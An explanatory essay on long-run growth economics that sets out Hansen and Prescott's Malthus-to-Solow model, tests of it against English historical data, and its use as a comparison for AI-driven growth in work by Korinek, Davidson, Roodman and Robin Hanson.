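# Hansen and Prescott's "Malthus to Solow" model as a comparison for AI-driven growth

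## Growth before and after 1800, and why economists of AI compare the two

"Malthus to Solow," a 2002 paper by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in the *American Economic Review*, presents a single model of long-run economic growth before and after about 1800. It seeks to explain why ordinary people's living standards hardly changed for centuries before then and have kept rising in the industrial countries since. In their model, production at first needs land, which is in fixed supply. As knowledge grows, a way of producing that needs no land becomes profitable, firms adopt it, and income per person begins to rise.

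Economists who study artificial intelligence look back at this episode because AI might remove a different limit on output. If machines could do all the work that people do, output would no longer depend on the number of workers, much as it largely stopped depending on the amount of land. Judging whether growth would then change as sharply as it did around 1800 requires a few basic concepts from growth theory.

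### Inputs, output and productivity

A production function is a rule that links inputs to output: two ovens and five bakers make 1,000 loaves a day. Economists usually count labour, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment that people have made) and sometimes land. For an economy that uses only land and labour, a common form is

Y = A Zᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ

where Y is output, Z is land, L is labour and α is a number between 0 and 1. The term A is total factor productivity, or TFP: how much output a given bundle of inputs yields. If the same ovens and bakers turn out 1,100 loaves because someone has found a better way to prove the dough, the bakery's TFP has risen by 10 percent.

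Doubling both land and labour doubles output, but land is a fixed factor, an input whose quantity nobody can increase. Adding only labour brings diminishing returns, meaning that each extra worker adds less output than the one before. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives the example of an ice cream maker who hires more workers but has only one machine. If α is 0.5, doubling the workers on the same land raises output by only 41 percent, so output per worker falls by 29 percent.

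The exponents also determine how income is divided. If firms compete and pay each input what its last unit adds to output, landowners receive the fraction α of all income and workers receive the rest. These fractions are called factor shares. If wages make up £60 of every £100 of income, the labour share is 60 percent.

Shares stay constant in this formula because its elasticity of substitution is one. The elasticity measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. If it is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for scarcity of the other, as when a taxi firm that cannot get petrol cars buys electric ones. If it is below one, they are gross complements. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of a cheese sandwich, in which a person's assembly speed limits the number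 of sandwiches however fast machines bake the bread and make the cheese. Much of the economics of AI depends on whether machines and people are gross substitutes or gross complements. As machines multiply, the labour share shrinks in the first case and grows in the second.

### Why income stood still

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population responds to living standards. If the supply of land is fixed, this response keeps income per person from rising for long, whatever happens to technology. Dividing the production function by the number of people, L, gives income per person as A (Z/L)ᵅ, which rises with productivity, A, and falls as more people share the land, Z.

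Suppose farmers learn a better crop rotation and A rises by 10 percent. At first everyone is 10 percent richer. Better-fed families raise more children, so the population grows and each person has less land to work. Each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so income per person falls until it returns to the level at which births just replace deaths, and the population stops growing. With α at 0.5, the population ends up 21 percent larger, with the same standard of living as before, and landowners earn 21 percent more rent from the same land. A plague has the opposite effect. The survivors have more land each, and wages stay high until the population recovers.

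Hansen and Prescott (1998), in a draft of *Malthus to Solow*, collected English figures to show the pattern. They divided money wages by a price index in which food had a weight of 80 percent, and found that the real wage in 1264 was the same as its average for 1750–1800. The index may have missed some improvement, such as better goods or cheaper goods outside the basket, but they point out that a modest gain over 536 years is a tiny rate of growth. The real wage departed most from its normal level after the Black Death. Between 1410 and 1510, the population was about a third below its trend and the real wage was more than 50 percent above normal. Land rents, which they plot from 1450, fell and rose with the population.

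Population and wages moved in the directions Malthus's theory predicts, but the size of the wage rise is harder to explain. In the simple formula above, losing a third of the population raises wages by 50 percent only if α equals 1, which would leave labour with no income. If α is 0.5, wages rise by about 22 percent. So either something besides scarce labour was raising wages in the fifteenth century, or the formula or the medieval series is too crude for this calculation.

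More recent work by Bouscasse and colleagues compares English wages with population decade by decade. From 1300 to 1450 the population halved and wages rose substantially. Both trends then reversed, and by 1630 wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Hansen and Prescott explain flat wages by assuming that useful knowledge was growing all along and that population growth absorbed the gains. The newer estimates imply that there were hardly any gains to absorb before 1600.

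Incomes also returned only slowly to their old level. By the same estimates, a doubling of real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, and half of the population loss from a plague remained more than a century later. A few centuries of modest progress could therefore keep wages well above their long-run level, which may explain the "golden ages" of pre-industrial history.

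### Why income began to rise

The standard account of modern growth goes back to the economist Robert Solow. In his model capital takes the place of land:

Y = A Kᵝ L¹⁻ᵝ

People save part of each year's output and invest it in new capital, K, while some of the existing stock wears out. Capital, like labour, has diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of laptops, where handing out more makes people more productive for a while, but eventually there is nobody left to use the next one. Accumulation by itself therefore slows, and stops when a year's investment only replaces what has worn out.

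Rising productivity keeps the process going. When A increases, each machine yields more, so further investment is profitable and the capital stock grows along with output. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year and β is one third, income per person grows by 1.5 percent a year in the long run. The added capital accounts for the extra half percentage point. Population growth does not cancel this, because a larger workforce can build more machines, while the supply of land is fixed.

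The British record after 1780 looks like this model and quite unlike Malthus's. Hansen and Prescott use figures for the United Kingdom. With output per hour, adjusted for inflation, set to 1 in 1780, they run as follows:

| Year | Output per hour (1780 = 1) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| 1780 | 1.0 | 11.1 |
| 1820 | 1.4 | 21.2 |
| 1870 | 2.6 | 31.4 |
| 1913 | 4.3 | 45.6 |
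| 1989 | 22.1 | 57.2 |

Output per hour rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989, or about 1.5 percent a year, while the population grew fivefold. In the land-and-labour economy with α at 0.5, that population growth alone would have cut income per person by more than half. The true gain in living standards may be larger, because price indexes measure new and better products poorly. Hansen and Prescott cite William Nordhaus, who found that the price of lighting had fallen a thousand times more than conventional indexes recorded.

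Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration in output during the Industrial Revolution to production becoming less dependent on land, rather than to faster productivity growth. Steam power allowed energy to be produced without taking up land. After 1760, rents rose only modestly although labour and capital were growing very rapidly, which suggests that land was becoming less important in production. This supports Hansen and Prescott's emphasis on land, although the earlier part of the newer productivity series fits their account less well.

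British wages stagnated in the later eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a precedent that comes up in debates about automation. A common explanation is that the owners of capital took most of the gains from the new machines. Based on the same estimates, Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the stagnation to very rapid population growth, which was still pushing wages down, as in the Malthusian model. If they are right, the episode is weaker evidence of how automation affects wages.

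### The comparison with AI

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has drawn the parallel most directly. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024), a summary of his research for the *NBER Reporter*, divides economic history by which input is the bottleneck and which inputs are reproducible, meaning that the economy can make more of them. In the Malthusian age, land was the bottleneck and labour was reproducible, since people multiplied whenever there was food for them. In the industrial age, factories could produce capital in any quantity, but population no longer kept pace, so labour became the bottleneck. As technology advanced and capital accumulated, the scarcity of labour raised living standards in advanced economies to about twenty times their earlier level. AI and robots that could do human work would make labour reproducible again.

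A longer paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), gives each age its own production function. Output is A F(T, L) in the Malthusian age, where T is land and L is labor, and A F(K, L) in the industrial age, where K is capital. It becomes A F(K, L + M) after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, where M is computing power and robots. Because K and M can both accumulate without limit, nothing in the last formula limits output, and growth speeds up. Wages fall, however, because workers compete with machines that do the same work, and the value of that work declines as the machines become more plentiful.

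This argument depends mostly on the sum L + M, which treats machines as perfect substitutes for people, a much stronger condition than gross substitutes. The sum also assumes that robotics catches up with AI soon after AGI arrives. Korinek accepts both assumptions to see what follows. He also lists reasons why some demand for people might last, such as laws that require human judges and patients who want a human therapist, though he expects many of these to weaken over time. He and Philip Trammell have developed more general models of automated production that allow imperfect substitution.

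The two transitions would therefore affect workers in opposite ways, because industrialisation made labour the scarce input and AI would end that scarcity. Korinek expects land, raw materials and perhaps energy to remain in limited supply and to become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour. An economy in which labour multiplies freely while resources are fixed is close to the one Malthus described, except that most of the labourers would be machines. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised this possibility earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2018), where they speculate about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny" after the creation of superhuman AI.

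Korinek's three formulas describe the ages but not the transition between them. Hansen and Prescott model the transition, with both ways of producing available from the start, and Tom Davidson cites them for this. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he asks whether AI could push the growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year by 2100. He gives Hansen and Prescott's paper as an example of the "step-change" view of history, in which growth shifted once, around the Industrial Revolution, from a slow steady rate to a faster one. He also classes Robin Hanson's sequence of growth modes as a step-change view, though it allows for several such shifts.

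Davidson gives more weight to a rival account, in which growth sped up gradually over thousands of years. More people had more ideas, more ideas raised output, and more output fed more people. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. AI workers could restore it, since higher output would pay for more of them. Roodman (2026) fits a smoothly accelerating curve of this kind to gross world product and gets a median date of 2047 for an explosion of output.

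In both accounts, population once grew with output, but they differ over where ideas come from. In Hansen and Prescott's step-change model, productivity grows at a fixed rate set from outside the model, so extra people only leave less land for each person. In the gradual account, extra people also produce more ideas. The evidence does not settle which account is right. In favour of the gradual account, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's finding that, among five regions cut off from one another for some 10,000 years, those with larger populations at the start had more advanced technology by 1500. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's curve predicts, and the figures for ancient output are too poor to show whether growth had been rising before then. Davidson grants that the step-change view lends less support to a forecast of explosive growth, but adds that anyone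 who uses it to rule out such growth still has to explain why a change that has happened before could not happen again.

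## Hansen and Prescott's model and how it fits English history

Hansen and Prescott imagine an economy that makes a single good in two ways. Family farms use land, capital and labour, a method they call the Malthus technology. Factories use only capital and labour, the Solow technology. The production functions are:

- Malthus technology: Yₘ = Aₘ Zᵅ Kᵠ L¹⁻ᵅ⁻ᵠ
- Solow technology: Yₛ = Aₛ Kᶿ L¹⁻ᶿ

Z, K and L again stand for land, capital and labour, and the exponents are again factor shares. On farms, landowners receive α of all income, owners of capital receive φ, and workers receive the rest. In factories, owners of capital receive θ and workers receive 1 − θ. TFP is Aₘ on farms and Aₛ in factories, and each grows at its own constant rate.

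Hansen and Prescott assume that farms and factories make the same good, which lets the cheaper method displace the more expensive one regardless of what people like to buy. In a similar earlier model by the economist John Laitner, the two sectors make different goods, and factories come to dominate only if demand shifts in a particular way as people grow richer.

Energy is perhaps the closest real case of the model's shift from production that needs land to production that doesn't. In 1560 draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88 percent of the energy used in England and Wales, and all of them needed land for fodder, food or trees. By 1850 total energy use was 28 times as large and coal supplied 92 percent of it, according to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

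### When factories become profitable

A factory owner pays a wage, w, for each worker and a rental rate, r, for each unit of capital, and sells each unit of output at a price of 1. The cheapest mix of inputs spends the fraction θ of costs on capital and 1 − θ on labour. If a unit of output costs c to make, the factory therefore uses θc/r units of capital and (1 − θ)c/w units of labour for it. Putting those amounts into the Solow production function gives

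1 = Aₛ (θc/r)ᶿ ((1 − θ)c/w)¹⁻ᶿ

and solving for the cost gives

c = (r/θ)ᶿ (w/(1 − θ))¹⁻ᶿ / Aₛ

Opening a factory pays if c is less than 1, which means that

Aₛ > (r/θ)ᶿ (w/(1 − θ))¹⁻ᶿ

This inequality, the switch condition, determines whether the first factory would be profitable at the wage and rental rate of an economy that has only farms. If θ is 0.4, r is 0.4 and w is 0.6, the right-hand side is 1. If the wage then rises by half and r stays the same, the right-hand side rises to 1.28, so a factory has to be 28 percent more productive to break even.

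Farms can always operate in the model, because land has no other use and its rent adjusts to whatever they can afford. If almost everyone left for the factories, the few who stayed would have so much land each that farm work would pay better than factory work. Farming therefore shrinks towards zero as a share of the economy but never disappears.

Hansen and Prescott call the switch inevitable. In the Malthusian phase, population growth cancels the gains from better farming and capital grows in step with population, so output per worker and output per unit of capital both stay constant. Wages and rental rates are fixed fractions of these, so they stay constant too, and so does the right-hand side of the switch condition. Solow TFP keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds the right-hand side.

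A Solow technology whose TFP starts at a quarter of the break-even level and grows by 1.2 percent a year, the rate in Hansen and Prescott's 1998 draft, comes into use after about 116 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take nearly 1,400 years.

The switch to factories doesn't require factories to improve faster than farms. Better farming produces more people instead of higher wages, so it doesn't raise the productivity factories need to be profitable. But this depends on population responding to income. *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023) studies a simpler version of the model in which population grows at a fixed rate regardless of income. In that version, the switch happens only if Solow TFP grows faster than farm output per person. Without the Malthusian response, farm wages could rise indefinitely, and slowly improving factories might never become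 productive enough to match them.

Once factories open, population growth can't push wages down as far, because the number of factories, unlike the amount of farmland, can grow with the workforce. People move from farms to factories until the two pay the same. After that, wages depend more and more on factory productivity and capital per worker, both of which are rising.

### The simulated Industrial Revolution

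Hansen and Prescott simulate the switch with parameter values that match pre-industrial England at the start and rich countries after the Second World War at the end. People in the model live for two periods of 35 years each. The young work, consume part of their wages and use the rest to buy capital and land. When old, they live on the rent from both and on the sale of the land to the next generation.

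Labour receives 0.6 of income in both technologies. Capital receives the other 0.4 in factories, while on farms capital receives 0.1 and land 0.3. Hansen and Prescott had no good data on factor shares for the early period and chose 0.1 for capital's share on farms after trying various low values.

Malthus TFP grows by a factor of 1.032 every 35 years. For income per person to stay constant, population must grow by a factor of 1.032^(1/0.3), or about 1.11, over the same period, which is 0.3 percent a year. Solow TFP grows by a factor of 1.518 every 35 years, so once farming is negligible, income per person grows by a factor of 1.518^(1/0.6), or about 2, which is 2 percent a year.

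Hansen and Prescott base the model's population growth rule on the economist Robert Lucas's data on regions of the world since 1750. As living standards rise from the Malthusian level to twice that level, population growth rises linearly from 0.3 percent a year to about 2 percent, which doubles the population every 35 years. Growth then falls linearly, reaching zero when living standards are 18 times the Malthusian level, and the population stays constant after that.

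The model economy starts with only farms, and output per worker stays flat for several periods. Once the switch condition holds, the share of capital and labour on farms falls below 1 percent within three generations. Growth in output per worker rises each period towards its long-run rate, while population growth rises sharply and later falls.

The value of land also falls relative to output. Hansen and Prescott compare this with American farmland, which was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870, 78 percent in 1900, 37 percent in 1929, 20 percent in 1950 and 9 percent in 1990. They think the 1990 figure would be below 5 percent without farm subsidies.

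The model matches the direction of change in land's value relative to output, but not the levels. With the draft's parameters, land before the switch is worth roughly nine years' output (about a quarter of the output of a 35-year period), which is ten times the American ratio in 1870.

### Tests against English data

The simulation cannot show why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke point out that economists using models of this kind usually take the date from the historical record and choose parameters that make the model reproduce it.

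The same is true of the most detailed test so far. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, run the published model, with the same switch condition and population rule, on English data for 1245–1845. They take the productivity of the Malthus technology from estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark, averaged over 25-year periods. No comparable series exists for the Solow technology, so they set its TFP to first pass the threshold in 1745. They also remove a fifth of the population in each period from 1295 to 1445 to represent the plagues.

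With these inputs, the model tracks fluctuations in English income per person quite well and reproduces the fall in population up to 1445. After that, the actual population grew faster than the simulated one, especially from 1750. Without the plague shocks, the simulated population is up to three times too large. If the shocks continue until 1620, the simulated population falls to about a third of the actual figure between 1550 and 1750. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that plagues and Malthusian responses alone cannot explain population in those two centuries.

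Their experiment on timing is more informative. In Clark's series, productivity peaks around 1445 and then drops considerably. Hansen and colleagues test what would have happened if it had kept growing. The switch to factories still comes in 1745 despite the better farming, because population grows, income per person sinks back towards its Malthusian level, and the threshold falls with it. This illustrates the inevitability argument with real data. But the newer methods catch up just as soon without stagnant farming, which is hard to reconcile with the introduction's claim that three centuries of stagnation let them catch up.

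Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the decline in Clark's series to an error in the 2010 version, which Hansen and colleagues use. The error creates a false drop of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550, and Clark corrected it in 2016. Hansen and colleagues say that their result on timing holds despite plausible errors in measured productivity. The experiment suggests that this is because the threshold returns to the same level in any case.

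The assumptions can also be checked against the newer English estimates. In the table, the first column uses the 1998 draft, the second the 2020 simulation, and the third the estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues, with growth rates converted to rates per decade where necessary.

| | 1998 draft | 2020 simulation | Estimates for England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on land before industrialisation | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
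| Productivity growth per decade before factories | 0.9% | Clark's series | 0 before 1600, then 2% |
| Productivity growth per decade in early industry | 12.7% (factories) | 3.9% until 1870 (factories) | 5%, 1810–1860 (whole economy) |
| Rise in population growth per decade if income doubles | 19 points | 21 points | 3 to 6 points |

In Hansen and Prescott's model, the switch to factories can still happen if productivity did not grow before 1600. If farming never improves, population and wages stay constant, and so does the level of Solow TFP at which factories open. Solow TFP can still grow until it reaches that level. But it is harder to believe that knowledge useful in factories grew steadily through centuries in which measured productivity did not grow.

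The gap in the last row matters more. The population rule makes population growth respond to income at least three times as strongly as it did in England. Population growth therefore returns wages to normal within a few generations in the model, whereas in England this took centuries. The threshold is constant only in the very long run, and a plague or a period of good growth could keep it high for a long time. A wage 50 percent above normal, as in the fifteenth century, raises the threshold by 28 percent if the rental rate does not change.

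The simulated economies also shift away from land too quickly. In the 2020 version, more than 95 percent of capital is in the Solow technology by 1870. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860, so it was still more than half its earlier value after a century of steam power. If land and labour are gross complements, their exponent overstates land's share of income. That could explain some of the difference in level between their estimate and the draft's 0.30, but it is less likely to explain why land's role declines faster in the simulations.

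Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke date the switch without using GDP. In their simplified model, the share of workers on farms falls at a constant percentage rate once factories open. They measure that rate in data from after the Second World War and project it backwards to the year when everyone would have been in farming. This gives 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India. In both Britain and America, growth in GDP per person rose after the estimated date. The rate at which workers left farming also predicts how quickly American growth approached its long-run level over 140 years.

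This result is striking for such a simple model, and it supports the idea that growth speeds up as production moves out of a sector with a fixed factor. But the British date is open to doubt. Bouscasse and colleagues cite direct estimates by Patrick Wallis and others in which agriculture's share of English workers began a long fall around 1600. If so, the share did not fall at a constant rate, and the shift out of agriculture began two centuries before the projected date.

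### What drives productivity

The main objection to the model is that it assumes, without explaining, the growth in Solow TFP that makes the switch inevitable. Solow TFP grows at the same rate before anyone has built a factory as it does afterwards, although much practical knowledge about factories presumably comes from running them. Hansen and colleagues accept that the 2002 article studies the consequences of technological progress, whereas Oded Galor and David Weil, in a model published in 2000, try to explain the progress itself.

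Galor and Weil's model adds education to the feedback between population and ideas in the gradual account of growth. At first, progress is slow and families are poor. Schooling brings little return, so families use any gain in income to have more children. As the population grows, technology eventually changes fast enough to raise the return to education, and parents choose to have fewer children and teach them more. Better-educated children then speed up progress again. Fast growth and falling birth rates thus have a common cause, and the model doesn't need a second technology that is unprofitable at first and becomes profitable later.

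The English evidence does not fit a simple version of this story either. Productivity began to grow around 1600, when the population was only about as large as it had been in 1300, so population size alone cannot explain why growth started then. Education may explain the timing better. Bouscasse and colleagues list the spread of printing and the rise in literacy among the plausible causes, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade. Their dates narrow the list of possible causes but do not show which one was responsible.

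Another explanation comes from the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that high British wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines such as the spinning jenny. Under the switch condition in Hansen and Prescott's model, however, high wages make factories harder to start, because factories spend the same fraction of their income on labour as farms do and do not benefit when rents fall. The two arguments are compatible if high wages encouraged people to invent the machines and so raised Solow TFP, but the model does not include this effect of wages on invention.

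Hansen and Prescott acknowledge a similar gap concerning fertility. In their population rule, birth rates fall at high incomes because they fitted the rule to data that show this fall, and they write that their theory is "silent as to why this occurs." They suggest two possible reasons. One is Lucas's argument, close to Galor and Weil's, that parents choose between having more children and investing more in each child. The other, which they think may suit their model better, is that factories create paid jobs that draw people away from work at home. They compare this with the jobs that brought American women into the workforce in the 1970s and 1980s.

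Hansen and Prescott also note that the word "inevitable" applies only because their model leaves out institutions that hold back new technology. In earlier work, Prescott and Stephen Parente studied how policy can keep productivity low, for example by protecting monopolies. Such policies lower Aₛ in the switch condition, so factories become profitable later, or perhaps never. Hansen and Prescott suggest that this may be why the Industrial Revolution began in England and not in China, where the stock of useful knowledge may have been greater.

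## Robin Hanson's growth modes and his model of machine labour

Hansen and Prescott's model contains a single switch, from farms to factories. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats that switch as one of a series. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he divides two million years of world output into growth modes, eras in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval. He then works out how fast output would grow in another mode if it resembled the earlier ones. This method is curve-fitting, with very little economics behind it. A companion paper gives an economic model of what happens once machines are cheap enough to do people's work.

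### Hunting, farming and industry

Most of the output figures come from the economic historian Brad DeLong. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), he multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person, which for early periods he inferred from the rate of population growth. Income per person hardly changed for most of history, so the early part of the series mainly reflects population. Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced the earlier ones with newer population estimates, which start from genetic evidence of about ten thousand people two million years ago.

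Hanson fits the resulting 54 data points with a sum of exponential curves, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A curve that starts very small but doubles quickly makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, then comes to make up most of it. If a sector starts at a millionth of output and doubles every ten years while everything else stands still, it is about half the economy after 200 years.

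The best sum has four curves, and Hanson finds one of them hard to interpret. It doubles every 58 years and dominates only from 1730 to 1903, apparently because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual for a plain sum to capture. He therefore also tries combining an old curve, x, and a new one, y, as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. The changeover is sharper when a is larger and more gradual when a is close to zero. This version needs only three curves, and Hanson prefers it. The table gives the doubling times from both fits, with the year in which each later mode begins to dominate.

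| Mode | Sum of four curves | Blend of three curves (preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years, from 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |
| Possible next mode | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

In the preferred fit, farming displaces hunting abruptly (a is 2.4), which makes sense to Hanson because the two competed for land and labour. Industry comes in gradually (a is 0.094). He suggests that better farming freed workers for industry and that industrial technology improved farming.

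Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time. In this fit, the industrial curve overtakes the farming curve only in 2020, and the farming curve slows total growth until well after that. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will be about as large as the earlier ones. In his preferred fit, output doubled 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and doubles 144 times faster under industry than under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next growth mode. He takes a third ratio from the evolution of animals, whose maximum brain size doubled every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 150 times faster than that, which gives 2.1 weeks.

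The date is much less certain. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did before giving way, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of each mode's own curve instead gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson illustrates the speed of the change with a mode that first noticeably affects growth in 2041, after which the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than it did between two million BC and 2040. He is more guarded in the abstract of his final version, where he writes that the record only "weakly" suggests a doubling time of days.

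Hanson tested the method by fitting the curves to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the next century. World output grew 37-fold in that time. The sum of four curves forecast a 35-fold increase, but the preferred version forecast only a 22-fold increase because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late.

Since then, the preferred version has erred in the other direction. Its parameters imply that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but actual output doubled, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020).

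The agreement on about two weeks also depends on which curves Hanson fits. The four-curve version describes the past almost equally well but gives possible next doubling times from 18 days to four years. An earlier version of the paper, which Hanson cites in his work on machine labour, gave a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without any such change.

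Two transitions between human economies, or three if brain growth counts as an earlier mode, would be a small sample even if the data were good. DeLong notes that population estimates mostly agree, except around 5000 BC, where one authority's figure is about eight times the others'. That gap equals three doublings, while Hanson attributes fewer than eight to the whole farming mode, which he dates as starting at almost exactly that time. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six population datasets it reviews as "educated guess-work." In course notes from 2026, DeLong still calls his own long-run numbers "guesses."

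Even perfect data would not explain why a faster mode begins. As Roodman points out, Hanson's sum oddly implies that the growth process behind industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become visible. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size, density or technical level, but his curves contain no such threshold. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, complain that most older models of a technological singularity don't spell out how AI or any other technology would produce one within standard economics. The same objection applies to Hanson's growth modes.

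### Separate modes or one acceleration

The rival reading does have an economic mechanism, the feedback between people, ideas and output. Michael Kremer applied it to world population in 1993, and David Roodman later applied it to world output. The core of both models is the equation

growth rate = s yᴮ

where y is population or output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Kremer used population figures reaching back a million years and ending in 1960, before fertility fell worldwide. He estimated B at 1.22, which means that doubling the population more than doubles its growth rate. Roodman's estimate, for output since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

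Roodman explains the acceleration with an example economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, all four inputs double. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used with twice the technology, yield four times the output. People can now reinvest four times as much, so in the next generation each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36.

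If B is positive, output in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, evidently as a joke, announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman added random shocks to his model, partly in the hope that an explosion would become possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, an eventual explosion is still practically certain. The median date is 2047, and the 95 percent confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. He considers AI the most likely cause of an explosion and exhausted natural resources a possible cause of collapse.

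Hanson reports that the best accelerating curve fits his data with an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for his growth modes. But his four curves have eight adjustable numbers, while an accelerating curve of the usual form has three.

Roodman's own check is stronger evidence against a single acceleration. He fitted his model to the data before a given date and compared the next observation with the range of simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were low in the simulated range. A break in the nineteenth century followed by steadier growth, as in Hanson's account and in Hansen and Prescott's, would produce this pattern.

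Roodman's best counterargument is the theoretical point that growth tends to speed up or die away if technology depends on how much the economy can invest in it. In standard growth models, output grows at a steady rate only if the modeller assumes that something else, such as technology, does too. Hansen and Prescott make this assumption about TFP.

The growth rate may not be constant even within the industrial era. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that TFP rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises, and both Hanson's constant doubling times and Hansen and Prescott's constant rates would be wrong.

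The two readings predict different growth in the years before another surge. On Roodman's smooth curve, which leaves out random shocks, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left until the explosion). With B at 0.55 and the explosion in 2047, world output should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Its average growth rate since 2000 was 3.7 percent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

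In the growth-mode view, a switch to faster growth can come with little warning, because a new sector can double very quickly while it is still too small to affect total output. Ordinary growth today is therefore only weak evidence against a coming switch, which also makes the theory harder to test. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that both readings point to a dramatic speed-up this century, but acknowledges that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

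### When machine workers become worth buying

In an article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson names human-level machine intelligence as a technology that could bring about the next speed-up. He had already modelled how in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). The production function is

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

where M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including education, and α now belongs to labour. Labour is the sum H + U, in which H is human workers and U is machines that can do the same work. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, whereas machine workers replace them. Investors can put money into either, at the same price, P, per unit. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years, as the price of computer hardware had been doing.

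Owning a machine worker costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. If the interest rate is 5 percent and a machine able to do one person's job costs £100,000, owning it costs about £40,000 a year. While people earn less than that, nobody buys one and U stays at zero. Once the yearly cost falls below the wage, investors buy machine workers until the two are equal.

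Machine workers are thus in the production function from the start, like Hansen and Prescott's factories, and are used only once they are profitable. Hanson stresses that there is no special date on which anyone "invents" machine intelligence. High wages delay the switch in Hansen and Prescott's model, because factories have to hire people, but bring it forward in Hanson's, because machine workers replace people.

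The long-run growth rate of output is

g = (g_A + α g_H + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth of general technology, g_H is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets g_A at 1 percent, g_H at 1.5 percent, α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Before the threshold this gives

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percent a year, which doubles output every 16 years. After the threshold labour is something that investors can buy at the falling price of computers, so its exponent moves from α to γ:

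(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

Output now grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

The jump depends heavily on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of 2.9 percent without machine workers and 4.3 percent with them, so automating labour would raise growth by only about half.

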